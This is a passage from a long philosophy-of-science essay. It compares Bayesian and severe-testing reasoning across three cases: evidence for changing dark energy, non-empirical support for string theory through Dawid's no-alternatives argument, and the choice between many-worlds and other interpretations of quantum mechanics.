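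The width of the prior matters here too. A prior covering only a quarter of that area, but still including all the values that fit well, would multiply the Bayes factor for changing dark energy by four, so the second row would favour change by about 2 to 1. These data therefore don't clearly support constant dark energy, but on either prior they provide little evidence against it. Other Bayesian comparisons, including one in *Early against Late* (Zapata, Carrion and Garcia-Arroyo, 2026), also find that the evidence is weaker than the significances suggest. *Cosmological constraints from the DESI DR1 Bispectrum Full-Shape and DR2 BAO* (2026) found a "strong" preference for change using a quick approximate criterion, but notes that this may overstate the preference compared with a full calculation.

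### One percent in the brightness of a supernova

The last two rows of the table use the same supernova survey before and after its team improved the calibration. A scientist who gave a prior probability of 10 percent to the hypothesis that dark energy changes over time would have ended at 75 percent with the old calibration and 8 percent with the new one. One who started at 50 percent would have ended at 97 percent with the old calibration and 43 percent with the new one. The change in calibration affected these final probabilities more than the difference in priors did.

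Ong and colleagues found that, assuming constant dark energy, supernova data with the old calibration conflicted with DESI data at 2.95 sigma. They had made 248 such comparisons, so they set a threshold of 2.88 sigma, at which they would expect about one false alarm. The recalibration reduced the conflict to 1.96 sigma. A model in which dark energy changes over time had fitted better because its two extra quantities could absorb the mismatch. This is Duhem's problem again, with the calibration as the auxiliary hypothesis.

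The significance fell less than the Bayes factor did. *Supernovae Unite* (Camilleri, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that the recalibrated survey still gave about 3.2 sigma when combined with DESI and a larger set of microwave background data. New mass estimates for the supernovae's host galaxies raised the Pantheon+ result from 2.8 to 3.2 sigma and lowered Union3 from 3.8 to 3.4. A companion paper, also titled *Supernovae Unite* (2026), concludes that all three supernova collections now give about three sigma.

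Camilleri and colleagues merged Pantheon+ with the recalibrated survey to make a sample of 2,884 probable supernovae. They hid the cosmological results from themselves until the analysis had passed checks they had set in advance. The corrections they made after seeing the results changed those results by at most 0.3 sigma. When they added data from DESI and the microwave background, they found a 3.3 sigma preference for dark energy that changes over time, but the Bayesian comparison favoured it only weakly. The agreement between samples makes a fault in any one of them a less likely explanation for the preference, though the samples share many supernovae.

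On 30 November 2026 the British cosmologist George Efstathiou argued that the case for changing dark energy is still not compelling. In *A precise test of the ΛCDM cosmology with baryon acoustic oscillations* (2026), he combined DESI with the merged supernova sample, leaving out the microwave background, and found a preference for change of only 1.6 sigma. With the recalibrated survey the preference was 2.0 sigma, but it fell to 0.25 when he removed the nearest supernovae, which other telescopes had observed. He argues that cosmologists need to match the brightness of near and distant supernovae to about 0.01 magnitude, or 1 percent, before they can reject constant dark energy. Small errors in the microwave background data could also look like a change. The amount of matter in the universe inferred from those data differed from the DESI and supernova value by 3.1 sigma or 1.3 sigma, depending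 on which analysis of the microwave background he used.

Prior belief affects how cosmologists react. Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, quotes Efstathiou as saying that the DESI team claims only a 1 in 50,000 chance that the result is a fluke, but "I'm more confident than that that their interpretation is wrong." The astrophysicist Catherine Heymans told Schilling that she was "very convinced" by the result, citing the team's experience and equipment. She also finds the standard model unsatisfactory because it does not explain why dark energy exists. Both could accept the same p-value and still disagree, because a small chance of a fluke does not rule out a calibration error, just as it did not for OPERA.

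At the end of 2026, the combined data still disagree with constant dark energy by about three sigma, but the Bayesian evidence that dark energy changes is weak. Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026) reports that the final results of the Dark Energy Survey also do not quite fit the standard model of cosmology. On Mayo's account, the claim that dark energy changes has not yet passed a severe test, because small calibration errors could produce much of the discrepancy.

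### What a threshold decides

In practice, the five-sigma rule mainly decides when physicists may use the word "discovery". *Statistics for Searches at the LHC* (2013) suggests that, after allowing for the look-elsewhere effect, chance stops being a believable explanation nearer to three sigma. A fixed threshold prevents a team from lowering it after seeing its own result, but it also holds very different claims to the same standard unless physicists adjust it informally.

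Any fixed threshold implies some combination of prior belief and a judgment of how bad each kind of error would be. Suppose, for illustration, that a false announcement is 1,000 times as bad as failing to announce a real particle, and that the particle is as likely as not to exist. Physicists should then announce it only if the Bayes factor exceeds 1,000. If the theory predicts exactly the observed signal, that takes 3.7 sigma. If the particle could have any of 100 equally probable masses, it takes 4.8 sigma locally, close to the traditional five. If the particle's prior probability is also only one in a thousand, it takes 6.1 sigma.

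Lyons proposed separate thresholds to make these considerations more explicit. He suggested three sigma for producing single top quarks, which the Standard Model predicted, and seven for supersymmetry, a speculative theory in which every known particle has a partner. He suggested five for both the Higgs boson and dark energy. The evidence that dark energy changes has not met that standard.

Cosmologists don't need five sigma to decide what to test next. The most useful new data would come from measuring near and distant supernovae with the same well-calibrated instrument, because this would directly test the assumption Efstathiou doubts.

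## String theory: support for a theory without experiments

Unlike cosmologists who disagree about dark energy, physicists who disagree about string theory do not know which measurements would help resolve their disagreement. The theory proposes that electrons, photons and all other particles are tiny vibrating strings, and that the way a string vibrates determines which particle it is. One of the vibrations has the properties physicists expect of the graviton, a particle that would carry gravity. String theory might therefore describe gravity together with the other forces, which no experimentally confirmed theory does.

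Experiments have not confirmed string theory, but many experts trust it. The philosopher Richard Dawid argues that they can have good reasons to, including that physicists have searched for another theory that could do the same job and failed to find one. Critics reply that the search may have failed because the problem is hard or because too few people looked.

### Why physicists cannot test it yet

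The strings are probably so small that physicists would need collisions about a million billion times as energetic as those at the Large Hadron Collider to observe them directly. At energies physicists can reach, string theory should agree with the Standard Model and general relativity. Dardashti and Hartmann point out in *Assessing Scientific Theories* that only a prediction those theories do not share would distinguish string theory from them.

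The theory is also incomplete. According to *Realism and Ontology in Quantum Mechanics and String Theory* (2025), nobody knows its fundamental equations. Physicists have five versions, which they regard as descriptions of a single theory. They understand these versions mostly through approximations and cannot derive the theory's observable consequences from its basic principles. The theory requires extra dimensions of space, which could curl up in an enormous number of ways, each with different particles and forces. An experimental result might rule out some of these ways without ruling out the theory.

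### Whether a theory has to be falsifiable

In 2014 the cosmologist George Ellis and the astrophysicist Joseph Silk argued in *Nature* that a theory has to be testable to count as science, however elegant it is and however much it explains. They wanted string theorists to say what evidence would persuade them to give up the theory. They also feared that physicists who relaxed the requirement of testability would damage public trust in science.

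The American physicist Sean Carroll had argued earlier that year that scientists should stop using falsifiability to decide what counts as science. He said a theory should instead be definite, meaning that it makes clear claims about the world, and empirical, meaning that scientists ultimately judge it by how well it accounts for data. String theory is definite in this sense because it describes what would happen at very high energies, even if nobody can build a machine to check.

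Carroll is right that the size of our colliders doesn't affect whether particles are strings, but Ellis and Silk's question still matters to anyone deciding how much to trust string theory. General relativity gained support in 1919 because the eclipse measurements could have contradicted it, and string theory has not faced a comparable test.

The dispute is partly about the word "confirmation". Dawid (2017), in *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics*, responds to the complaint that "non-empirical confirmation" suggests that a theory is established and needs no further testing. Bayesians use "confirmation" for any rise in probability. Dardashti and Hartmann say that a theory whose probability rises from 1 to 5 percent has gained confirmation, though nobody should accept it yet. Dawid adds that non-empirical arguments have never conclusively established a theory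 in any science, and he doesn't expect them to do so in physics.

### Dawid's three grounds for trust

By non-empirical evidence, Dawid means observations of a kind that the theory itself could not predict, such as facts about how research has gone. He gives three grounds for trusting a theory:

- Scientists have looked hard for alternatives and have not found any.
- The theory explains things that its inventors were not trying to explain.
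- Similar theories in the same field usually succeeded when experimenters tested them.

String theory's unexpected explanations include gravity. Physicists first developed the theory in the late 1960s to describe the force that holds atomic nuclei together, and only later recognised that one of its vibrations was the graviton. In the 1990s they used it to calculate the entropy of certain black holes, and the answer matched a formula they already had from other theories.

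The Higgs boson is Dawid's best example of an earlier success. Physicists strongly believed in the Higgs mechanism from the 1980s on, because they knew of no other way to account for the data. They were confident in the general mechanism, but not in any particular version of it. Experimenters found the particle in 2012.

Dawid thinks that all three grounds support the further hypothesis that few possible theories meet the requirements. If there are few, scientists will have trouble finding alternatives, and the theories they find will often turn out to be right. This would also explain why a theory built for one problem unexpectedly solves others. When hundreds of theories could each solve one of ten problems, there is no reason to expect a theory built for one of them to solve the rest, but if only one theory is possible, it has to solve them all.

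Dawid doesn't think any of the three arguments is strong enough alone. A failed search for alternatives may show only that scientists were not clever enough. Past successes are irrelevant if the new theory is unlike the old ones. A theory may explain several things because the problems are connected, in which case a rival might explain them equally well. Dawid leaves out elegance and gut feeling because scientists have no clear way to measure them and neither involves observing anything beyond the theory and its supporters.

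He also claims only that string theory is viable, which is more modest than claiming it is true. He calls a theory viable if it agrees with all the data experimenters could collect within some range, such as up to a certain energy. He thinks viability is a better target than truth because physicists know that some of their most successful theories are not strictly true.

### The no-alternatives argument

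Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, put the first ground into mathematical form. Their argument has four variables:

- T says that the theory is empirically adequate, meaning that it agrees with all past and future observations.
- F says that scientists have not found an alternative that meets the same theoretical requirements, explains the existing data and predicts the results of certain future experiments.
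- Y is the number of such alternatives that exist, whether or not anybody has thought of them.
- D is the difficulty of finding one, which also depends on scientists' ability and resources.

Two theories count as different only if they make different predictions and solve the problem in different ways. Changing the value of one constant does not create a new theory, because otherwise anyone could produce alternatives without effort.

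The argument needs five assumptions.

1. For someone who already knows how many alternatives exist, the failure to find one says nothing more about whether the theory is adequate.
2. The number of alternatives and the difficulty of the problem are independent.
3. Having more alternatives never makes a failed search more probable, and greater difficulty never makes it less probable.
4. Having more alternatives never makes it more probable that the theory is adequate.
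5. There are at least two possible numbers of alternatives for which the smaller number makes both the theory's adequacy and, at some level of difficulty, a failed search more probable.

It follows that P(T|F) is greater than P(T), so the failed search raises the theory's probability. To see why, write yᵢ for the probability that exactly i alternatives exist and dⱼ for the probability that the difficulty is j. Write tᵢ for the probability that the theory is adequate if there are i alternatives, and fᵢⱼ for the probability that scientists find none of them at difficulty j. Then

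P(T and F) − P(T) × P(F) = the sum of dⱼ × yᵢ × yₖ × (tᵢ − tₖ) × (fᵢⱼ − fₖⱼ),

where the sum covers every difficulty j and every pair of numbers with i smaller than k. The fourth assumption ensures that the first bracket is never negative, and the third does the same for the second bracket. The fifth makes at least one term positive, provided that the relevant difficulty has some probability. The left side is therefore positive, which means that T and F are more probable together than they would be if they were independent.

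The result holds even for someone who thinks there may be infinitely many alternatives, as long as that person isn't certain of it. *A note on "The no alternatives argument"* (2014) proves a more general version that does not need the second assumption.

### An example with nine possible rivals

Suppose the theory scientists have has either no alternatives or nine, and that nine is four times as probable. The problem is equally likely to be easy or hard. If there are nine alternatives, scientists have a 10 percent chance of missing them all when the problem is easy and a 90 percent chance when it is hard. Suppose also that exactly one of the possible theories is adequate, and that scientists were equally likely to think of any of them first. Their theory is then certain to be adequate if it has no alternatives, and has a 10 percent chance of being adequate if it has nine.

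| Alternatives | Problem | Prior | Chance of finding none | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | easy | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| none | hard | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| nine | easy | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| nine | hard | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.60 |

The failed search raises the probability that there are no alternatives from 0.20 to 0.33, and the probability that the theory is adequate from 0.28 to 0.40. But it also raises the probability that the problem is hard from 0.50 to 0.77. Dawid and colleagues acknowledge that a failed search can support the claim that the problem is hard more than it supports the theory, which would weaken the argument.

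### How much a failed search is worth

The theorem shows only that the probability rises. Menon (2018), in *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument*, objects that the rise may be negligible, and that Dawid needs a non-negligible rise. The next table shows the effect of changing one assumption in the example.

| Assumption changed | Theory adequate, before | Theory adequate, after |
|---|---|---|
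| None | 28% | 40% |
| Problem is hard with 95% probability | 28% | 30% |
| Problem is easy with 95% probability | 28% | 68% |
| Only a 1% chance that there are no alternatives | 11% | 12% |
| A 70% chance that there are no alternatives | 73% | 84% |

The Bayes factor in favour of "no alternatives" over "nine alternatives" is 1 divided by the chance of finding no alternatives when nine exist. In the original example that chance is one half, so finding none doubles the odds. If physicists would almost certainly have missed the alternatives, finding none has almost no effect. A scientist who initially thought there was a 1 percent chance of no alternatives hardly changes her mind in either case.

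Menon objected that the no alternatives argument is significant only if the priors are chosen implausibly. Dawid (2021), in *Does the No Alternatives Argument need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, replied that the necessary priors are plausible in a successful research field. If physicists have often produced theories that later passed their tests, that suggests that few alternatives existed in those cases, and perhaps in this one too. In Dawid's view, this track record also answers the worry that scientists are simply not able to think of the alternatives, because that inability could not explain why their theories kept succeeding.

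In the last row of the table, however, most of the support comes from the track record, which brings the theory's probability to 73 percent before anyone considers the failed search for alternatives. If the record consists of theories that also had no known alternatives, it already includes the effect of failed searches, so a physicist who then adds the failed search for alternatives to string theory counts the same kind of evidence twice.

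It is also unclear which theories belong in the record. *String theory, Einstein, and the identity of physics* (2021) calls it "awkward" to include general relativity. Newton's theory of gravity is a worse case for Dawid. In 1853 astronomers knew of no serious alternative to it, and general relativity was still in the catch-all. Dawid could answer that Newton's theory was viable for nearly every measurement astronomers could make then. That answer helps string theory less, because its supporters want to know what happens at energies far beyond the reach of present experiments.

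Dawid accepts that string theory is much harder than its predecessors and that physicists may therefore be worse at judging what alternatives exist. He thinks the unexpected explanations reduce this worry, since physicists must understand the subject fairly well to find them. This is reasonable for the mathematics they have worked out, but they could understand string theory well and still know little about its rivals.

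### Who has searched, and for what

The physicist Carlo Rovelli works on loop quantum gravity, another approach to combining gravity with quantum theory. In *The dangers of non-empirical confirmation* (2016), he points out that string theory has alternatives. String theorists can answer that loop quantum gravity doesn't try to describe all the forces, so it doesn't meet the same requirements. Rovelli replies that any theory lacks alternatives "under suitable assumptions", and that the assumptions may be wrong.

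His objection limits how probable the argument can make string theory. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that nature does not meet the requirements physicists have imposed, in which case neither string theory nor any of the nine alternatives is adequate. The probabilities in the original example then fall by half, from 28 and 40 percent to 14 and 20 percent. Even a proof that no alternatives exist could raise string theory's probability only to 50 percent.

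It also casts doubt on the fourth assumption. So few theories might qualify because a requirement is mistaken, just as a wrong answer in a crossword can leave hardly any words that fit. Fewer alternatives would then make the theory *less* likely to be adequate. Van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.'s no alternatives argument*, attacks the same assumption with a different example. He imagines ten equally probable hypotheses, five of which imply some background claim. When scientists rule out one of the five, the background claim becomes less probable, and he concludes that the other four should lose probability too. But ruling out one hypothesis already leaves the remaining nine with the right probabilities, so lowering the four counts the same evidence twice. He is right, more generally, that an empiricist who does not already accept that the number of unknown theories affects a theory's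 probability will not find a proof of it in this argument.

The failure to find alternatives is also weak evidence that none exist if few people looked. Suppose alternatives exist and each group searching for one has a 5 percent chance of success. Two independent groups would both fail 90 percent of the time, so their failure favours the view that there are no alternatives by a factor of only 1.1. Fifty independent groups would all fail 8 percent of the time, and the factor would be 13. But if all fifty learned the same methods and accept the same requirements, they will tend to miss the same theories, much as OPERA's second run failed to reveal the loose cable.

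Dawid, in *String theory can survive even without empirical evidence*, says that fewer physicists work on the other approaches. The physicist Daniele Oriti argues in *No alternative to proliferation* (2017) that physicists should deliberately develop competing theories. Oriti notes that cautious scientists usually claim only that a theory is the best one available. Dardashti and Hartmann agree that the no-alternatives argument may require physicists to change how they work, since they do not usually set out to multiply theories. Dawid also says, in *Meta-Empirical Confirmation* (2020), that his view gives a reason to pursue alternatives, not suppress them. So a physicist who uses the no-alternatives argument to discourage other research is undermining that argument.

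### Whether the search could be a severe test

On Mayo's account, a claim gains no support from a search that would probably have ended the same way if the claim were false. In the example, if there were nine alternatives, scientists would have found at least one of them 90 percent of the time if the problem was easy, but only 10 percent if it was hard. The claim that there are no alternatives therefore passes with a severity of 0.9 or 0.1. A Bayesian can average over the two cases, but an error statistician has to find out whether the problem is easy or hard. The claim would also be false if there were only one alternative, and that one could be harder to find than any of the nine.

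Mayo (2013), in *The error-statistical philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, says that when a statistical model passes a check, the data may indicate only that the model lacks the flaws the check could have detected. By the same standard, decades of work on quantum gravity may rule out the kinds of alternatives to string theory that physicists would probably have found, but it does not rule out all alternatives.

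The search for alternatives could be a severe test of narrower claims. Mathematical proofs can exclude a whole class of theories, including ones nobody has written down. *That Damned Equation* (2026) describes how proofs in the 1970s and 1980s showed that a standard way of turning gravity into a quantum theory breaks down, which set a challenge for every later proposal. Such a proof can be valid however few people have looked for an alternative, though its conclusion still depends on its assumptions.

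Physicists could also estimate how good they are at searching for alternatives by checking how long scientists took to find a second solution to earlier problems that turned out to have several. The philosopher Kyle Stanford has argued from similar historical cases that scientists regularly fail to think of the theories that later replace their own. If he is right, the search for alternatives has a high error probability and should carry little weight on both accounts.

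The black hole calculation was a better test, because it could easily have given the wrong entropy. It supports the claim that string theory agrees with accepted theories about those black holes. But nobody has measured the entropy of a black hole, so the calculation could only compare string theory with other theories.

### Fitting a model and then trying to break it

In December 2015 philosophers and physicists met in Munich to discuss these questions. The journalist Natalie Wolchover reported that several philosophers there thought Bayesian confirmation had replaced Popper's falsificationism. The statistician Andrew Gelman protested in a blog post, *Gathering of philosophers and physicists unaware of modern reconciliation*. He and the statistician Cosma Shalizi use Bayesian methods but think the most successful of these methods fit better with a sophisticated form of Popper's view.

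Statisticians such as Gelman use Bayes's theorem to fit a model, and then test the model against data. Suppose a statistician assumes that 100 people's reaction times follow a bell curve. She uses a prior and the data to estimate the curve, and then has a computer simulate 1,000 sets of 100 reaction times from the fitted model. If only two of the sets include a time as slow as the slowest real one, the model makes very slow times too rare and she should improve it. She never calculates the probability that the model is true. Gelman does not think such probabilities make sense for scientific hypotheses, although he grants that calculating them can be useful in many settings.

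Mayo welcomes this as a non-Bayesian check on Bayesian models, but she warns that it needs the same care as other tests. When a model fits the data poorly, either the prior or the rest of the model could be wrong, which is an instance of Duhem's problem. Gelman and Shalizi acknowledge that a good fit is little evidence for a model unless the test was severe.

Their approach is of little use where there are no data. A physicist cannot compare simulated strings with real ones, and someone who rejects assigning probabilities to theories has no use for a theorem about how a theory's probability rises. Gelman suggested that his methods would help with the parts of theoretical physics that predict observable things, and left the details to physicists. A reader replied that people working on quantum gravity still need some guidance, and that Dawid's account seemed to be the only one available.

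In *Embracing undecidability*, Martins (2020) offers a compromise by treating Dawid's arguments as advice, based on past cases, on choosing priors and on what to work on, while denying that they can replace data in changing a probability. A strict Bayesian has no reason to make this distinction, since a fact about the research process is evidence like any other. But the distinction is sensible when nobody can say within a factor of ten how often a search like this one would fail.

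### The dispute in 2026

Physicists still disagree about string theory. In *Are Strings Still Our Best Hope for a Theory of Everything?*, Wolchover (2026) calls the argument a "forever war". Dawid recalls string theorists being very confident in the 1990s and physicists from rival programmes pushing back strongly in the early 2000s. He maintains that the arguments for the theory's viability look no weaker than they did 25 years ago.

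A new argument may bear directly on the number of alternatives to string theory. The Mexican news site NVI Noticias reported in *Reabre Teoría de cuerdas el debate sobre la naturaleza del cosmos* (June 2026) that researchers at the California Institute of Technology had shown that string theory emerges from basic principles. Such a derivation is better evidence than a failed search for alternatives, because it also excludes those that nobody has thought of. It cannot show that nature obeys the principles, so Rovelli's objection still applies.

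Philosophers have also begun to apply Dawid's ideas elsewhere. *The burden of Fundamentality* (2026) considers a no-alternatives argument for superdeterminism, a proposal that explains quantum experiments by denying that experimenters' choices are independent of what they measure. It concludes that superdeterminism is far from the only viable option. *What Naturalness Measures* (2026) objects that Dawid assesses whether physicists' existing trust in a theory is rational, but doesn't explain why they came to trust one kind of theory and not another.

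*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Linnemann and Wüthrich, 2026) addresses the more general problem of priors. In frontier research, new evidence often fails to reduce disagreement between people with different priors, and the no-alternatives argument can even increase it. In the table above, one physicist starts at 28 percent and another at 11 percent. After the same failed search, they are at 40 and 12 percent, so the gap has grown from 17 to 28 percentage points.

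The two physicists may still agree about what to fund. No planned experiment has much chance of revealing strings, so that prospect cannot justify much spending now. But string theory has led to new mathematics, which is valuable whether or not particles are strings. Both physicists also have reason to fund work on alternatives. If someone finds one, the more confident physicist will have to reconsider, and if a broad and varied search finds none, the sceptic will have a better reason to take string theory seriously.

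## Many-worlds quantum mechanics: choosing between theories that predict the same results

Physicists test quantum mechanics all the time, but several accounts of what it describes predict the same results in practice. In one, called many-worlds, every possible result of a measurement occurs, each in its own branch of reality. The American writer and AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *The Dilemma*, on the website Read the Sequences, that ordinary scientific rules leave the choice open while Bayesian reasoning settles it in favor of many-worlds. The Oxford physicist David Deutsch (2015), in *The Logic of Experimental Tests, Particularly of Everettian Quantum Theory*, also defends many-worlds but refuses to assign probabilities to theories.

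### One result out of several

Physicists describe a particle with a wavefunction, which changes smoothly according to an equation that Erwin Schrödinger published in 1926. A wavefunction can be a superposition, which combines several possibilities, such as two positions. The possibilities interfere with one another like overlapping water waves, so a superposition has observable effects that a particle in one unknown position would not have. But measuring the position gives a single value. Physicists calculate the probability of each value with the Born rule, which squares the size of the corresponding part of the wavefunction.

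Schrödinger's equation never reduces a superposition to one value. When a particle in a superposition meets a measuring device, then according to the equation the device enters a superposition too, and so does anyone who reads it. In Schrödinger's example, a radioactive decay would release poison into a box with a cat, and the equation predicts a superposition of a living cat and a dead one. The measurement problem is to explain why we only ever see one or the other.

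Textbooks usually give some version of the Copenhagen interpretation, in which a measurement makes the wavefunction "collapse" to one result. Nobody has specified exactly what counts as a measurement. Gibney (2025), in *What does quantum mechanics say about reality?*, describes several rivals, including three that treat the wavefunction as real:

- In many-worlds, which the American physicist Hugh Everett proposed in 1957, the wavefunction never collapses. The device and the observer join the superposition, which divides into branches, and a version of the observer in each branch sees one result.
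- In pilot-wave theory, which Louis de Broglie suggested in 1927 and David Bohm revived in 1952, particles always have definite positions and the wavefunction guides them. Valentini, in *Schrödinger's blunder created the quantum measurement problem*, argues that the problem arose only because Schrödinger kept de Broglie's waves and threw away the particles.
- In collapse theories, wavefunctions collapse at random without any measurement, very rarely for a single particle but almost at once for a large object. Quanta Magazine (2022) calls these theories additions to quantum mechanics more than interpretations of it.

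Many-worlds and the Copenhagen interpretation predict the same results for every experiment physicists can now carry out. Their predictions could differ if someone made a measuring device interfere with itself after it had recorded a result, but a defender of Copenhagen could then say that the collapse happens later. Pilot-wave theory agrees with both if the particles' starting positions follow the Born rule. Gibney mentions a 2025 claim that the speed of particles tunnelling through a barrier conflicts with pilot-wave theory. If the theories do give the same statistics, either that measurement should also conflict with ordinary quantum mechanics or someone has derived the prediction incorrectly. Collapse theories make different predictions from all the others, and physicists have begun to test them.

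### Science or Bayes

Yudkowsky describes a traditional ideal of science in which a new theory is accepted after it predicts something the old one did not and the prediction passes a test. Many-worlds makes no new prediction that anyone can check, and it adds countless worlds that nobody can see, so physicists who decline to adopt it are "obeying the rules of Science". He thinks a Bayesian should easily favour many-worlds, because the simplest equations that fit the evidence contain no exception for large objects. Collapse requires such an exception, and it would be the only process in physics that is faster than light, non-linear and informally specified.

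Yudkowsky measures a hypothesis's simplicity by the length of the computer program needed to express it. A simplicity prior halves the hypothesis's probability for each extra bit (binary digit) in its program. The number of possible programs doubles with each bit, so longer programs must on average get a smaller share of the total probability. Arbital's *Bayesian view of scientific virtues* gives an example in which a theory starts 20 bits behind, at odds of about a million to one against it. If each observation favours the theory by 4.5 to 1, ten observations are enough to overcome those odds.

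Theories that predict the same results never get such observations. Write M for many-worlds, C for the Copenhagen interpretation and E for all the experiments so far. Then

P(M|E) / P(C|E) = [P(M) / P(C)] × [P(E|M) / P(E|C)] = [P(M) / P(C)] × 1.

The posterior odds equal the prior odds, no matter how many experiments physicists do. If collapse adds one bit to the program, the odds are 2 to 1 for many-worlds, and if it adds ten bits, they are 1,024 to 1. Someone who thought collapse made the program ten bits shorter would end up with odds of 1,024 to 1 against many-worlds.

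So Bayes's theorem by itself doesn't favour many-worlds, and a subjective Bayesian can coherently prefer collapse. Yudkowsky also needs the claim that a simplicity prior is the right one. In *Science Isn't Strict Enough*, also on Read the Sequences, he says that people who don't know the correct prior may not choose whichever one they like, but have "a new guessing problem". He compares this to breast cancer screening, where the base rate and the test's error rates determine a woman's chance of having cancer, whatever anyone would prefer to believe. But that base rate comes from counting how many women have cancer, and there is no similar count of universes to supply a prior for many-worlds.

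In the same essay, Yudkowsky complains more broadly that science leaves individuals to decide which hypotheses deserve testing. Kuhn had described similar freedom in the choice between theories without regarding it as a fault. At eighteen, Yudkowsky had a theory that he later considered stupid. He had made sure it had testable consequences, which was all the rules of science required, but following those rules could not show him that he had picked the wrong hypothesis. He admits that the rules have a purpose, because people reason badly without decisive experiments, and if elegance were enough to justify a theory, someone would soon add angels to physics. He objects to scientists who hold their private beliefs to a standard suitable only for settling public disputes.

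This distinction is sensible, since a physicist can think many-worlds probable without wanting textbooks to present it as established. It also makes the conflict between science and Bayes smaller than Yudkowsky's title suggests. Rationally Speaking (2010) objected that he gives no argument for such a conflict, and that many philosophers of science consider Bayesianism a very successful model of scientific practice. Salmon had already counted simplicity among the things that raise a hypothesis's prior probability. Yudkowsky's argument succeeds against the rule that only new predictions count, but scientists already break that rule whenever they dismiss a needlessly complicated hypothesis without testing it.

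### What counts as simple

If simplicity concerns laws, the number of worlds does not count against many-worlds. Simple laws can produce many worlds, just as a short program can produce a very long output. For example, a program that prints every whole number up to a billion can be shorter than one that prints a particular billion-digit number with no pattern. Many people still find it odd to call a theory with countless worlds simple, and Blackshaw, in *Many minds, not many worlds, constitute quantum reality*, objects to its "extravagant multiplying of entities".

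Someone still has to decide that the preference for simpler theories applies to their laws. In *Why Many-Worlds is not like Copernicanism*, Aaronson describes how supporters compare many-worlds to Copernicus's astronomy, because in both cases preferring the simpler theory leads to a larger picture of the universe. He disputes the comparison. Even if it holds, it is awkward for supporters because Copernicus's system was simpler only by some ways of counting.

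The length of a program also depends on the programming language. Translating between languages adds at most a fixed number of bits, which hardly matters when data keep accumulating in favour of one hypothesis. Here no data favour either hypothesis, so the difference between languages continues to matter. Collapse might take ten extra bits in one language but save two in another that had collapse as a built-in instruction. The odds would change from 1,024 to 1 in favour of many-worlds to 4 to 1 against it. Yudkowsky says one could write out both programs and count the lines, but he doesn't do so. A rule for when collapse happens would plausibly make the program longer in most languages we would naturally use, but how much longer is much less certain.

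Collapse is an extra physical law only on some views. A reader commenting on the essay at Overcoming Bias pointed out that Caves, Fuchs and Schack, "the most radical Bayesians I know", all reject many-worlds. In their approach, a quantum state expresses someone's degrees of belief about what they will observe. Collapse is the change in those beliefs when the person sees a result, so there is no physical process to add to the program. Yudkowsky's comparison assumes that the wavefunction describes something real, which these Bayesians deny.

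### Where the probabilities come from

The calculation above also assumed that many-worlds gives the same likelihoods as its rivals. Critics doubt this because if every result occurs, it is unclear what it means for one to be more probable than another. Suppose a measurement has a 90 percent chance of giving result A and a 10 percent chance of giving B, and physicists repeat it ten times. In many-worlds, all 1,024 possible sequences of results occur. Only 11 of them contain A nine or more times, so if each sequence counted equally, the probability of getting A that often would be about 1 percent. The Born rule, which agrees with experiments, gives 74 percent.

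Any particular sequence of nine As and one B has a probability of about 0.039 by the Born rule, but only 1/1,024 if all sequences count equally. For a Bayesian, ten measurements with that result would therefore give a Bayes factor of about 40 to 1 against many-worlds, so its supporters need a reason to weight the branches by the Born rule. The physicist Adrian Kent argued in 2010, as Deutsch recounts, that many-worlds provides no such reason, and that the sizes of the parts of the wavefunction therefore play no role and the theory is untestable.

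Deutsch and the philosopher David Wallace had already argued that someone who accepted many-worlds, made no assumptions about probability and followed certain principles of rational choice would bet exactly as if the Born rule gave the probabilities. Even if this is right, it shows how to bet once one believes the theory, but not why the results in our branch should count as evidence for it when other versions of us see contrary results. Some philosophers have extended the argument to cover evidence, but Deutsch doesn't accept their approach because he doesn't think evidence can support theories.

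Supporters of many-worlds could add the Born rule as a further law. The theory's program would still be shorter than Copenhagen's, which must include both the same rule and a collapse. But supporters would still have to explain what the rule's probabilities are probabilities of.

### Deutsch's defence

Deutsch follows Popper in treating a theory as a conjecture, and adds that it must be an explanation. He considers an explanation bad if it fails to account for the facts it is about, conflicts with other good explanations, or could easily be adapted to account for anything. In his view, an unexpected result makes a theory "problematic", but scientists refute it only when they also have a good rival explanation of the same facts. He also holds that a result that agrees with a theory gives it no support.

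On this account, scientists can reject a theory that has never made a false prediction. Suppose one theory predicts result A every time, and its rival implies only that every possible result occurs somewhere. If experimenters get A a hundred times in a row, their results are consistent with both theories, but only the first explains why they always got A, so they should reject the rival.

Deutsch argues that many-worlds is more informative than that, and he supports this claim with the betting argument. He imagines two gamblers who accept different quantum theories and bet on the results of measurements. If one loses heavily, that gambler's theory becomes problematic and the other's does not, so an experimenter who knows both theories should reject the loser's. In some branches the results will be misleading, and scientists there will reject the true theory. Deutsch accepts this consequence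 because he thinks no method can guarantee the truth.

Deutsch then turns the objection about probability against theories in which nature is random. Strictly, a 90 percent probability implies nothing about what will happen. A claim about probability becomes testable only if scientists adopt a rule for treating very improbable results as a problem, and Deutsch thinks a rule about how scientists should think has no place in a description of nature. But his own argument depends on rules about how rational gamblers should choose, which he acknowledges are also norms and not facts about nature. His account therefore has less of an advantage over these theories than he suggests.

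Deutsch thinks the usual collapse theories fail, even without an experiment against them, because they do not explain what happens during a collapse or between measurements. He and Yudkowsky agree that scientists can choose between theories whose predictions match. Deutsch doesn't have to pick a programming language, but he has no way to settle a disagreement about which explanation is better. He expects scientists who disagree to pursue different research. Pilot-wave theory is a hard case for him because it describes what happens between measurements. He still rejects it because it relies on random starting positions.

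### What the experiments have tested

In Mayo's terms, experiments that confirm many-worlds' predictions cannot severely test it against pilot-wave theory, because the results would have agreed with many-worlds just as well if pilot-wave theory were true. These experiments do severely test what the two theories share, such as the Born rule's predictions for the systems physicists have measured.

An error statistician can reasonably leave the rest open. But the same reasoning would also leave open whether many-worlds should include undetectable angels, since no experiment severely tests the version with angels against the version without them. Nearly everyone would dismiss the angels, and a Bayesian can explain why with a prior that favors simpler theories. The no-alternatives argument doesn't apply here, because physicists already know several alternatives.

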